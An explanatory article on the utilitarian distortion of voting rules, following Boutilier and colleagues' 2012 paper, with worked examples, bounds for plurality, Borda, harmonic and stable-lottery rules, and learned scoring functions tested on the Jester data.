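# Craig Boutilier and the utilitarian distortion of social choice functions

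## Hidden utilities, reported rankings and the measure called distortion

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision, such as which candidate to elect or which restaurant to book. In most of the theory, each member submits a ranking of the options from best to worst, and a voting rule determines the winner. A ranking leaves out how strongly anyone feels. Someone who finds the first option slightly better than the second can submit the same ranking as someone who would be miserable with the second.

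In 2012 six computer scientists asked how much that omission can reduce a group's welfare, and which voting rules keep the loss small. They presented their answer, *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, at the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce in Valencia. Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu were then at the University of Toronto, Ioannis Caragiannis at the University of Patras, and Simi Haber, Ariel Procaccia and Or Sheffet at Carnegie Mellon University. A fuller version appeared under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015.

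### Utilities, rankings and rules

In the model, a group of n people must choose among m alternatives. Each person has a utility for each alternative, a number (zero or more) that measures how much they value it. Each person ranks the alternatives from highest to lowest utility and may put equally valued alternatives in any order. The utility profile lists everyone's utilities, and the preference profile lists everyone's rankings. An alternative's social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities for it.

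A social choice function, or voting rule, takes the preference profile as its only input. A deterministic rule returns one alternative, while a randomized rule returns a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative and is evaluated by its expected social welfare.

Suppose five colleagues are choosing lunch. Three rank noodles first, pizza second and salad last; the other two rank pizza first, salad second and noodles last. Here are two utility profiles that fit these rankings.

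| | Noodles | Pizza | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, each of the three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Profile 1, each of the two | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Profile 1, social welfare | 2.50 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Profile 2, each of the three | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Profile 2, each of the two | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Profile 2, social welfare | 1.20 | 2.85 | 0.95 |

Noodles are best for the group in profile 1 and pizza is best in profile 2. A deterministic rule has to give the same answer for both profiles because its input is the same.

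The winner depends on the rule. Many familiar rules are scoring functions, which award a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking and elect the alternative with the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other, so noodles win here by three to two. The Borda count gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second and so on down to 0. With three alternatives, the points are 2, 1 and 0, and pizza wins with 7 against 6 for noodles and 2 for salad. Plurality makes the right choice if the true utilities are those of profile 1, and Borda does if they are those of profile 2.

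### Distortion

Sometimes the rankings give no guidance. In their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) describe a vote between a and b in which half the people prefer each. Suppose the rule elects a. The supporters of a may hardly care which alternative wins and value both at about 1/2, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. With 100 people, a then has a social welfare of about 25 and b of about 75. Electing b would have produced about three times as much welfare, but the ballots don't show this.

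Distortion is that factor in the worst case. Take a rule f and a preference profile σ. Go through every utility profile u that is consistent with σ, and for each one divide the social welfare of the best alternative by the (expected) social welfare of what the rule chooses. The distortion of f on σ is the largest such ratio, or strictly the supremum:

dist(f, σ) = sup over all u consistent with σ of [ max over x of sw(x, u) ] / E[ sw(f(σ), u) ]

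Here sw(x, u) is the social welfare of alternative x, and E is the expectation over the rule's lottery, which is unnecessary if the rule is deterministic. A distortion of 1 means the choice maximizes social welfare whatever the hidden utilities are. Taking the worst case over preference profiles as well gives a single number for the whole rule.

The distortion in the lunch example can be worked out by hand if each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do in the table. The worst case for noodles, which plurality picks, is that their three supporters are indifferent, with 1/3 for everything, while the other two people care only about pizza. Noodles then have a welfare of 1 and pizza has 3, so plurality's distortion on these rankings is 3. The worst case for pizza, which Borda picks, is that its two supporters are indifferent and the other three people care only about noodles. Pizza then has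 a welfare of 2/3 and noodles have 3 2/3, so Borda's distortion is 5.5. Tossing a fair coin between noodles and pizza has a lower worst-case distortion than either rule, about 1.7, because the coin picks the better of the two at least half the time.

This does not make Borda the worse rule in the ordinary sense. Profile 2 fits the rankings just as well as the extreme case does, and there Borda makes the best choice. Distortion is a worst-case bound, so it gives little information about typical outcomes.

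Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, mainly to compare existing voting rules. To get moderate distortion from deterministic rules, they had to make the strong assumption that utilities follow the Borda points. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010; journal version 2011) starts instead with voters that are software agents. These agents have exact utilities, but reporting them in full would take too much communication. In one example, a team of Mars rovers chooses among a million joint plans. Reporting a utility for every plan, on a scale of one to a million, would take each rover about 20 million bits, whereas naming a single plan takes 20.

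So they kept the voting rule simple and optimized the step before it, in which each agent translates its utilities into a vote. A rover might, for instance, vote for each plan with a probability equal to its utility for that plan. With enough rovers, the vote counts closely track social welfare. Because people can't be programmed to vote this way, the 2012 paper takes the translation as given (people rank by utility) and optimizes the rule.

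### Why settle for rankings

If people could simply report their utilities, we could find the best alternative by adding them up. Boutilier and colleagues give several reasons for using rankings instead. Behavioural economists have argued that people find it hard to construct utilities at all, and decision analysts and psychologists have long recognized that stating precise ones is laborious. Most people find it considerably easier to compare and order options. Much preference data also comes from observing choices, and a purchase shows that someone preferred one product to another, but not by how much. Some researchers still favour asking for numbers, as in range voting, where voters grade each alternative on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. Boutilier and colleagues take the more common view that people are far more comfortable ranking.

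They had group recommendation in mind more than elections, meaning software that suggests one option to several people at once, for anything from low-stakes consumer choices to public policy and corporate decisions. They also point to web search and product design. A 2011 position paper, Boutilier and Lu's *Probabilistic and Utility-theoretic Models in Social Choice*, explains why a page of search results counts as social choice. The search engine has too little data on any one user to personalize fully, so it pools the data on similar users and gives them all the same list. An online retailer choosing a few products to offer its customers is in much the same position. Boutilier and Lu add that approximation is acceptable in such settings, whereas voters in a political election would hardly accept an "approximate winner".

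### What adding up utilities assumes

The goal of maximizing a sum of utilities goes back to Jeremy Bentham at the end of the 18th century. Boutilier and colleagues explain that it assumes that people have cardinal utilities (numbers whose size matters, not just their order), that one person's utilities can be compared with another's, and that the group wants to maximize the sum. They concede that none of these assumptions is valid in all social choice settings.

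Comparing utilities between people is probably the hardest of them to defend. The standard theory of cardinal utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives strength of preference from choices between gambles. If you are indifferent between pizza for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of noodles and a 40% chance of salad, then your utility for pizza lies 60% of the way up from salad to noodles. An analyst can measure one person's utilities roughly in this way, but the gambles cannot fix the unit of the scale. If we multiply the utilities of the two pizza lovers in profile 1 of the table by three, they still accept and refuse the same gambles. But pizza now has a social welfare of 3.6 and noodles 3.3, so the best alternative for the group has changed although nobody's behaviour has. Boutilier and colleagues accept that the theory offers little foundation for comparing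 people's utilities. They also grant that many voting rules make no sense as attempts to maximize a sum of utilities, or even as rules that assume individual utilities exist.

They reply that the assumptions hold "at least approximately" in the settings they care about. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions and similar transactions, routinely assigns each participant a real-valued valuation and very often aims to maximize the total. The VCG mechanism does this by using payments to make honest reporting worthwhile. For anyone who already accepts this goal in e-commerce, rankings are a less burdensome way to get close to the maximum total.

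This answers an engineer well but a philosopher less well, because it shows that the assumptions are normal practice in a certain line of work, not that they are true there. Requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1, as the authors do in part of the paper, settles by convention how one person's utility compares with another's. The authors are less tied to the third assumption, because the part of their method that learns a rule from data could in principle serve other goals, such as making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

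Most of social choice theory leaves utilities out. Theorists in the axiomatic tradition list the properties that a reasonable rule ought to have and ask which rules have them. A different line of work, which dates to the 18th century and was revived by the economist Peyton Young, treats each ballot as a fallible judgment about which alternative is objectively best, and looks for the one most likely to be best. This approach suits only some questions. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a public website, RoboVote, that uses it for questions with a true answer, such as which stock will rise most tomorrow. For matters of taste, such as which film a group of friends should watch, the site picks a single winner with the methods of Boutilier and colleagues.

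### Boutilier, Lu and regret

The paper was part of Boutilier's longer effort to make good group decisions while asking little of each person. According to the University of Toronto's *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*, he received his doctorate there in 1992, returned as a professor in 1999 and joined Google as a Principal Scientist in January 2015. The journal version of the paper lists him as on leave at Google.

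The year before the Valencia paper, Lu and Boutilier studied a related problem in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*. There, even the rankings are incomplete, because each voter has answered only a few questions of the form "do you prefer x to y?". An alternative's maximum regret is the largest number of points by which it could trail the winner, across all possible ways of completing the rankings. They choose the alternative whose maximum regret is smallest, a criterion known as minimax regret.

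Boutilier's talk *Preference Elicitation and Preference Learning in Social Choice* gives an example in which a group uses incomplete Borda ballots to choose between tennis, the park and the pool. If the group chooses tennis, the worst completion of the ballots gives tennis 2 points and the park 4, a regret of 2. If it chooses the pool, the worst completion gives the pool 0 points and tennis 6, a regret of 6. Minimax regret selects tennis. The criterion can even select a compromise that would not win under any completion, because every alternative that could win might also turn out far worse.

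Regret also helps determine what to ask next, since only an answer that narrows the gap between the current choice and the rival that could beat it by the most can lower the maximum. Lu and Boutilier tested this with the Borda count on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They found a provably correct winner after about 12 comparisons per person, compared with about 21 for randomly chosen questions and 25 for sorting the full list. On 3,662 complete ballots from the Dublin North constituency in 2002, with twelve candidates, fewer than six comparisons per voter reduced the possible error to 18% of its starting value. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2019) later extended the approach to choosing several alternatives at once.

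Regret is the difference between the welfare of the best alternative and that of the chosen one, while distortion is based on their ratio. If the best alternative has a welfare of 3 and the chosen one has 1, the regret is 2 and the ratio is 3. With 30 and 28, the regret is still 2, but the ratio is only about 1.07. Lu and Boutilier measured regret in the voting rule's points rather than in hidden utilities. Caragiannis and colleagues applied it to hidden utilities and divided it by the number of people. In the lunch example, the worst-case regret is 0.4 per person for noodles and 0.6 for pizza, so both measures favour noodles here. When Caragiannis and colleagues tested rules that select several alternatives, the rule that minimizes worst-case regret did best on average, even when they scored the rules by distortion.

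### Three states of knowledge

Boutilier and colleagues analyse three models, which differ in what the designer knows about people's utilities and in what makes a rule optimal. In the worst-case model, the designer has only the rankings, and the best rule is the one with the lowest distortion on every preference profile. Boutilier and colleagues consider this model theoretically interesting but "certainly the least practical" of the three. The other two models cover the common situation in which something is known about how strongly people feel. In the average-case model, the designer knows a probability distribution from which each person's utilities are drawn independently, and the best rule maximizes expected social welfare given the reported rankings. The learning-theoretic model assumes neither a known distribution nor independence between people. The designer has only a sample of utility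 profiles, perhaps from earlier groups, and must use it to find a scoring function that will also do well for groups outside the sample. Boutilier and colleagues expected this model to have the greatest practical impact.

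## Choosing when only rankings are known

In the worst-case model, a rule has to do tolerably well for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. Without some limit on those utilities, no rule can do much better than ignoring the ballots and picking at random. Suppose that each of the m alternatives is somebody's favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less. If the person who ranks that alternative first values it at a million and everyone else's utilities are close to zero, the lottery yields only about 1/m of the possible welfare. Every rule's distortion therefore grows at least in proportion to m. A random pick matches this bound because it selects the best alternative with probability 1/m.

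Boutilier and colleagues therefore require each person's utilities to add up to 1, as in the lunch example. This unit-sum assumption gives everyone the same number of points to spread over the alternatives. A common substitute, the unit-range assumption, sets the utility of each person's favourite to 1 and does not fix the total.

Unit-sum and unit-range can disagree about what is best for a group. Suppose four diners like the same five of ten restaurants equally and dislike the rest, while a fifth diner likes only one of the other restaurants. Under unit-sum, each of the four gives 0.2 to each restaurant they like, so those restaurants total 0.8 each and the fifth diner's favourite wins with 1. Under unit-range, each of the five restaurants beats that favourite by 4 to 1. Neither result is obviously right. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues,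 2024) avoids choosing between the conventions by using a broader class that includes both, in which no single utility exceeds 1 and each person's utilities total at least 1.

### Why a single winner can go badly wrong

Even with unit-sum utilities, a deterministic rule can elect an alternative with much less total utility than the best one. In the earlier example of an evenly split vote between a and b, b could have three times the total utility of a when a is elected. With m alternatives, the indifferent supporters of a may value each alternative at only 1/m, and the ratio grows to m+1, or 11 with ten alternatives.

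Later work showed that the true figure is worse, of order m². Anshelevich and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with 80 people and ten alternatives. Eight of the alternatives have ten first places each. The other two, x and y, have none, but half the people rank x second and the other half rank y second. A rule that elects x or y may choose an alternative with zero welfare, since everyone may value only their first choice. Suppose the rule instead elects one of the eight, and its ten supporters rank x second but are indifferent among all ten alternatives. They give the winner a total welfare of 1, and everyone else may give it none. The 40 people who rank y second may split their utility equally between their top two, so y gets a welfare of 20 from them and 1 from the ten indifferent people. The ratio is 21, and it grows roughly as m²/4.

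The distortion of every deterministic rule grows at least as fast as m², and plurality achieves this order. At least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, and each values it at 1/m or more, since a favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², while no alternative's can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Caragiannis and colleagues tighten this bound to 1 + m(m−1), which is 91 for ten alternatives.

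Borda's distortion has no upper bound. If half the people rank four alternatives a, c, d, b and the other half rank them b, c, d, a, Borda elects c, with an average of 2 points per person against 1.5 for a and for b. Yet c may be worth nothing to anyone. Many people would call c a sensible compromise, and on typical utilities it may well be one, but the worst-case criterion rules out any alternative that nobody ranks first, however many people like it. Plurality's advantage also disappears when votes are noisy, as the section on language models explains.

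### What a lottery can and cannot do

Randomizing helps because the worst case no longer depends on a single fixed winner. A lottery that spreads its probability sensibly always has some chance of picking the alternative with the highest total utility. Boutilier and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that this benefit is limited.

If 100 people rank 100 alternatives and form ten groups of ten, each with its own favourite, any lottery over the alternatives gives at least one of the ten favourites a probability of at most 1/10. That favourite's group might value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 people value every alternative at 0.01. The favourite then has a welfare of 10.9, and every other alternative has 0.9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, so its distortion is at least 5.7. A deterministic rule would have a distortion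 of at least 101 on the same rankings.

With √m groups instead of ten, the argument gives a lower bound of order √m on the distortion of every randomized rule. The original proof gives √m/3, and Ebadian and colleagues note that the same analysis yields √m/2.

### The harmonic rule

To get near this limit, Boutilier and colleagues introduce the harmonic scoring function, which gives an alternative 1/k points for each ballot that ranks it in position k. These points are the highest utilities that the rankings allow. For example, a voter who ranks an alternative third values at least two others as highly, and the three utilities total at most 1, so the third is worth at most 1/3. An alternative's harmonic score is therefore an upper bound on its social welfare.

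With probability 1/2, the rule then picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the best alternative's score is high or low. With 100 people and 100 alternatives, the cutoff is about 23.7 points.

- If the best alternative scores at least 23.7, tails gives it a fair chance. All the scores together come to at most 100 × (ln 100 + 1), about 560, so the rule picks it with probability at least ½ × 23.7/560, or about 1/47.
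- If it scores less than 23.7, its welfare is also below 23.7, and heads does well enough. The average alternative has a welfare of exactly 1, because 100 people each distribute one unit over 100 alternatives. Heads comes up half the time, so the expected welfare is at least 0.5, again no worse than 1/47 of the best.

In general, the upper bound is 2√(m(ln m + 1)), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(log m). Boutilier and his coauthors hoped that the harmonic function would eventually become a standard scoring function, like plurality, Borda and veto (which gives one point for every position but the last).

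They also give a more intricate rule with a better bound for very large m. It builds a series of nested sets, starting with all the alternatives. An alternative stays in the next set only if, under some utilities that fit the ballots, it would be the best choice and a random pick from either the full set or the current one would have less than about 1/(3√m) of its welfare. The construction stops when fewer than 3√m alternatives remain or when the next set would be empty. The rule then chooses one of the sets at random and an alternative at random from that set.

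If the best alternative has dropped out, a random pick from one of the earlier sets is good enough. If it remains in a small final set, a random pick from that set has a decent chance of being it. The sets shrink so fast that there are at most log* m + 1 of them, where log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from m, to reach 1 or less. For m = 100, log* m is 4.

This gives a distortion of order √m log* m, very close to the limit, but the constant factor is large. The proved bound is 3√m(log* m + 1), which is 150 for m = 100, whereas picking uniformly at random guarantees a distortion of at most 100. By the same formulas, the bound for the nested sets falls below that of the harmonic rule only when there are more than 10³⁴ alternatives, so the method is of purely theoretical interest.

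### The best lottery for each set of ballots

A rule with a good overall guarantee can still give unreasonable results on particular ballots. In the lunch example, all five colleagues rank pizza above salad, yet the harmonic rule picks salad with about 28% probability. In *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions*, Benadè, Procaccia and Qiao (2019) make the same criticism of a rule of their own that outputs a ranking. Even if all the voters submit identical rankings, half the time the rule returns a random ranking.

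Boutilier and colleagues therefore care most about a rule that finds the lowest-distortion lottery for each preference profile separately. They show how to compute this lottery with a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are linear in the unknowns.

A lottery's distortion is determined by the utilities that make it look as bad as possible. For a fixed lottery, finding them is a linear problem. The utilities must respect the rankings, each person's must add up to 1, and a designated alternative must have the highest welfare. Solving this once with each alternative as the designated one gives the lottery's distortion. But the designer still has to choose the lottery, so the expected welfare contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, and the program is no longer linear.

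Duality removes the products of probabilities and utilities. Every linear minimization problem has a dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. The dual of the opponent's problem contains no utilities, and the lottery's probabilities appear in its constraints without being multiplied by other unknowns. To guarantee that the opponent can't push the result below a given level, the designer only has to find dual values that reach that level, and these can be added to the designer's problem as extra unknowns. One linear program with on the order of nm² variables then finds the optimal lottery.

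Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three people and three alternatives. The first person ranks the alternatives a1, a2, a3; the second ranks them a2, a1, a3; and the third ranks them a1, a3, a2. Since everyone prefers a1 to a3, there is no reason to give a3 any probability. Let p be the probability of a1 and 1−p that of a2.

If the lottery favours a1, the worst case is that the second person cares only about a2 and the others are indifferent. Then a2 has a welfare of 5/3, and the lottery has an expected welfare of 2/3 + (1−p), where p is the probability of a1. If it favours a2, the worst case is that the first and third people care only about a1 and the second is indifferent. Then a1 has a welfare of 7/3, and the lottery has an expected welfare of 1/3 + 2p. Raising p increases the ratio of the best welfare to the lottery's in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the best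 lottery makes the two ratios equal. This gives p = 10/17 (about 0.588) and a distortion of 17/11 (about 1.545). Choosing a1 for certain would have a distortion of 2.5, and choosing a2 for certain a distortion of 7.

Boutilier and colleagues could describe this optimal rule exactly, but they didn't know whether its distortion stays within order √m on every profile.

### What RoboVote used

The best-known application is the RoboVote website, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard launched in November 2016, as Spice reported in *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods* (2016). The site didn't choose winners by lottery, and it met none of the conditions under which Caragiannis and colleagues, some of whom built it, consider lotteries most practical: the group repeats the draw many times, the voters are well informed, or the voters don't mind the outcome, as with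 software agents.

They implemented the deterministic rule that minimizes worst-case regret. According to Benadè and colleagues, the site used that implementation to choose single winners and sets of winners, and used the older Kemeny rule when users wanted a full ranking.

To choose a single winner, the regret rule compares each alternative a with every rival b. For each pair, it takes the voters who prefer b to a and adds up 1 divided by the position in which each of them ranks b. It elects the alternative whose largest total against any rival is smallest. In the three-person example, the largest totals are 1 for a1, 2 for a2 and 2.5 for a3, so a1 wins. The site could also give its users a guarantee they could understand: its choice came within, say, 0.2 of the maximum total value, on a scale where all the voters' values for all the alternatives add up to 1, and no other choice had a better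 guarantee.

In simulations with eight voters and ten alternatives, the average regret was generally below 0.1, compared with a worst case of 0.5. Benadè and colleagues report that 98.3% of RoboVote's polls had ten or fewer alternatives. The bound proved for the harmonic rule is better than the bound for picking at random only when there are at least 15 alternatives, so we can infer little about polls among friends from the growth rates in these theorems.

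### Closing the gap

The remaining gap between √m and √m log* m was tiny, but the rule that eventually closed it is simpler than the one using nested sets and has a better constant. Ebadian and colleagues took the main idea from the study of committee elections. If a large group of voters finds none of its favourites among the likely winners, that group might be the one with strong preferences, in which case the distortion will be high. A rule can guard against this by drawing its winner from a representative committee.

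In the same example of 100 people and 100 alternatives, a committee of ten is stable if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than ten people prefer that alternative to all ten members. Some preference profiles have no stable committee, but every profile has a stable lottery, which is a random choice of committee that meets this condition on average.

The existence proof treats the problem as a game. A challenger picks an alternative at random from some distribution, and a defender who knows the distribution draws a committee of ten alternatives from it. For each person, the challenger's alternative is one of eleven draws from the same distribution, so the probability that it is strictly the best is at most 1/11. The average number of people, out of 100, who prefer it to every member of the committee is therefore at most 100/11, which is less than ten. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,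 the defender can do equally well by choosing a lottery over committees before the challenger moves. A single lottery therefore keeps the average below ten whichever alternative the challenger picks.

Half the time, the stable lottery rule picks uniformly from all the alternatives. The other half, it draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its ten members at random. Let W be the welfare of the best alternative. On average, fewer than ten people prefer it to every committee member, and each of them loses at most 1. Everyone else has a committee member they like at least as much. So the ten members together have an expected welfare of at least W − 10, and a random member has an expected welfare of at least (W − 10)/10. A uniform pick from all the alternatives has an expected welfare of 1. Averaging the two, the rule's expected welfare is at least (W − 10)/20 + 1/2 = W/20.

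The distortion is therefore at most 2√m, or 20 when m = 100, which is within a factor of four of the lower limit. The proof uses only the facts that no utility exceeds 1 and that each person's utilities sum to at least 1, so the same bound holds for unit-range utilities, where the best earlier bound was of order m^(2/3).

| Proved bounds on distortion, unit-sum utilities | m = 16 | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
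|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 241 | 9,901 | about 100 million |
| Uniformly random pick | 16 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nested sets | 48 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Harmonic rule | 15.5 | 47 | 639 |
| Stable lottery rule | 8 | 20 | 200 |
| Lower limit for any lottery (√m/2) | 2 | 5 | 50 |

### Honest voting

The analysis so far assumes that people report their true rankings. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their own expected utility by submitting a false ranking. The harmonic rule is strategyproof because each ballot adds a fixed amount of probability to the alternative in each position, whatever the other ballots contain. The amount is largest for first place and shrinks down the list, so a voter does best by listing the alternatives in their true order.

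Ebadian and colleagues credit this observation to Umang Bhaskar, Varsha Dani and Abheek Ghosh, who also proved in 2018 that no strategyproof rule can have a distortion below order √(m log m), which is the order of the harmonic rule. Requiring strategyproofness therefore increases the worst-case distortion by a factor of only about √(log m), so a designer who expects tactical voting has a good reason to prefer the harmonic rule to the stable lottery. The increase is larger with unit-range utilities. Every strategyproof rule has a distortion of at least order m^(2/3) in that setting, and the harmonic rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

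### Fairness to minorities

Maximizing total utility can leave a minority with nothing. If 51 people care only about a and 49 only about b, total utility is highest when a always wins. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also study proportional fairness. For each alternative, they divide each person's utility for it by that person's expected utility from the lottery, then average these ratios over everyone. The lottery's score is the highest of these averages, and lower is better. In the example, choosing a for certain has an infinite score because it gives 49 people zero utility. The lottery that picks a with probability 0.51 and b with probability 0.49 achieves the best possible score, which is 1.

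A designer who knows the utilities can always achieve a score of 1. Ebadian and colleagues prove that a designer who knows only the rankings can choose a lottery that keeps the score below 2(1 + ln 2m), whatever the utilities are. This bound is about 12.6 for 100 alternatives, and no rule can guarantee a score that grows more slowly than log m. On the three-person profile, the fairest lottery gives a1 a probability of about 0.586, almost the same as the 0.588 that minimizes distortion.

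This goal also avoids the hardest assumption behind adding up utilities, which is that they can be compared between people. If we triple one person's utilities, the numerator and denominator of that person's ratio both triple, so the score stays the same. For the same reason, the result doesn't need the unit-sum convention.

It guarantees a fair share of the probability, which makes sense when a city uses the lottery to divide a budget among projects. A group with a quarter of the residents could not then take a quarter of the money and make every member better off by more than the factor above. The guarantee is less reassuring when the group draws only once, because the 49 people may still get nothing. Requiring honesty also worsens the score much more here than it does for welfare, since every strategyproof rule has a score of at least order √m in the worst case.

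## Choosing when more is known about the utilities

A designer who knows something about how strongly people feel can ignore many of the cases that a worst-case rule guards against, so the best rule may be quite different.

### A known distribution

In the average-case model, each person's utilities are drawn from the same known distribution, independently of everyone else's, and no longer have to add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues require this distribution to be neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives symmetrically, but one person's utilities for different alternatives may still be correlated.

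The rule that maximizes expected welfare is then always a scoring function that awards position k points equal to the expected utility of the alternative a person ranks there. An alternative's expected welfare is the sum of its expected utilities for each person. Because people's utilities are independent, each term in the sum depends only on that person's own ranking, and by symmetry it depends only on the position of the alternative in that ranking.

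Boutilier and colleagues use a theorem of Peyton Young to give a different proof that maximizing expected welfare yields a scoring rule. Young considered rules that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and that may return ties. He showed that such a rule is a scoring rule exactly when it is consistent and continuous. Consistency means that if two groups vote separately and have some winners in common, the merged group elects exactly those common winners. Continuity means that if a group has a single winner, enough copies of that group will outweigh any other group. Maximizing expected welfare satisfies both conditions. An alternative's expected welfare in a merged group is the sum of its expected welfare in the two parts, so an alternative that leads in both parts leads overall. Each copy of a group with a single winner adds to that winner's lead, while the other group's contribution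 stays fixed, so enough copies decide the outcome.

The economist Jose Apesteguia and his co-authors had published a very similar theorem, with a direct proof, shortly before the 2012 paper. They assumed that each utility is drawn independently, which rules out correlation among one person's utilities.

If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal rule is the Borda count. One person's m utilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m+1 gaps of equal average length, so the alternative in position k has an expected utility of (m+1−k)/(m+1). This value falls by the same amount from each position to the next, so the alternative with the highest total is always the Borda winner. With three alternatives, the positions are worth 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the three-person profile of the previous section, a1 therefore scores 2, a2 scores 1.5 and a3 scores 1. The average-case rule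 picks a1 with certainty, whereas the worst-case lottery gave a2 a probability of about 41%.

Borda is therefore optimal here, even though its worst-case distortion is unbounded. In the earlier example with four alternatives, it elected the compromise c, which might have been worthless to everyone. When utilities are drawn from a uniform distribution, c is worth 0.6 to the average person, while a and b are each worth 0.5.

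Other distributions give different points. Suppose people either like or dislike each of four alternatives, with utilities of 1 and 0, and break ties at random. If they like each one with probability 1/2, the points are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16, so the largest gap is between second and third place. If they like each one with probability 1/10, the points are about 0.344, 0.052, 0.004 and 0.0001, which is nearly plurality. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, report that Gonczarowski and co-authors studied the rule for probability 1/2 under the name binomial voting and showed that it approximates the rule with the lowest expected distortion for any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1.

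The best rule for a distribution can still be poor. In an example from Caragiannis and Fehrs, there are 100 alternatives and 3,000 people, and each utility is 1 with a probability of 1 in 300,000 and 0 otherwise. On average, only one utility in the whole group is 1. The person who has it ranks that alternative first, but the other 2,999 people each rank a random alternative first, so the ballots don't show which first choice has the utility of 1. The best alternative has an expected welfare of at least 0.63, while no rule based on rankings has an expected welfare above 0.04. In general, the ratio of the two grows in proportion to m, the number of alternatives, as it does when picking at random. When utilities are 0 or 1, asking each person for one well-chosen utility reduces the ratio to a constant.

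The neutrality assumption is also hard to believe. It makes every ranking equally likely, a condition known as impartial culture, so no film or restaurant can be a general favourite. Boutilier and colleagues call this unrealistic. Under this assumption, the choice hardly matters in a large group. With 100 people, ten alternatives and uniform utilities, each alternative has a welfare of about 50, give or take 3, and the best averages about 54.

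In their first experiment, they generated 1,000 random utility profiles from the uniform model for each of four combinations of group size and number of alternatives, and compared the best available welfare with the welfare of Borda's choice. The average ratio was well below 1.01, and no profile had a ratio above 1.1. These ratios are for the utilities actually drawn, so they don't measure worst-case distortion. A random pick would average about 1.09 in the example with 100 people, so this was an easy test for Borda.

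### Learning a rule from earlier groups

The learning-theoretic model requires neither neutrality nor independence. Boutilier and colleagues limit the search to scoring functions, and the designer chooses the points that would have produced the most welfare across the sampled groups. An unrestricted rule might do better, but the only way to describe it may be to list its choice for every possible profile.

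Let ε be the shortfall in expected welfare that the designer will accept, compared with the best scoring function, and δ the acceptable probability of missing that target. With m alternatives, a sample of order (m log m + log(1/δ))/ε² groups is enough, and every method needs at least order (m + log(1/δ))/ε². Halving the permitted shortfall therefore takes about four times as many groups. Choosing among k-approval rules, which give one point to each of a person's top k alternatives, requires a smaller sample, of order log(m/δ)/ε², because there are only m−1 such rules.

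The upper bound for scoring functions comes from counting how many of them give different results on a sample of d groups. A scoring function is a list of m numbers, and changing the numbers matters only when one alternative's score overtakes another's. At most dm²/4 comparisons between scores need to be considered. They divide the space of possible lists into at most (2edm)^m regions, where e is about 2.718, and all rules in the same region give the same results on the sample. Having fewer regions lowers the risk that a bad rule does well on the sample by chance.

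Finding the best points is harder than collecting the sample. Most small changes in the points leave every winner unchanged, but some change a winner and make total welfare jump, so following a slope towards the optimum doesn't work. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the problem is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum on every sample. Their proof only rules out an efficient algorithm guaranteed to come within about 0.17% of the best welfare, so a fast method that comes within 1% may still exist.

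They solve the problem with a mixed integer program, in which some unknowns, including the points, can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. For every sampled group and every pair of alternatives, a 0-or-1 variable records whether one alternative scores at least as high as the other, and these variables determine the winners. With eight alternatives and 100 groups, the program has about 13,700 variables.

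Their test used Jester, a collection of 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes by more than 60,000 people. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 people who had rated all eight, and treated the ratings as utilities. From 100 training groups of 100 people each, the program learned to give 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0 points for first to eighth place. The gaps between first and second place and between seventh and eighth are 0.10, while the other neighbouring places differ by only 0.01. The computation took 23.6 hours and ended within 1.52% of the optimum.

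Boutilier and colleagues then divided the remaining people into 406 test groups of 100. The learned rule, Borda and the harmonic scoring function (electing the top scorer, without a lottery) all had average ratios below 1.009, and the worst ratio was roughly 1.1. For 3-approval, the average was 1.0113 and the worst about 1.15. The learned rule did slightly worse than Borda, which they attributed to mild overfitting, since 100 training groups are far fewer than the theory requires.

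These too are realized ratios, and the scale makes them look small. Boutilier and colleagues shifted the original ratings, which ran from −10 to 10, to run from 0 to 20. If the best joke averages 3 on the original scale and the chosen one averages 1, the ratio is 3. After the shift, it is 13/11, or about 1.18. The experiment also includes no random pick for comparison. Still, it suggests that the choice among sensible scoring functions made little difference to these people, and that a day of computing gave no improvement over Borda. The method should help more where utilities are very uneven, if a designer can get samples of them. Boutilier and colleagues concede that this may be difficult, and suggest interviews that use gambles or simple comparisons, or statistical models fitted to people's past choices.

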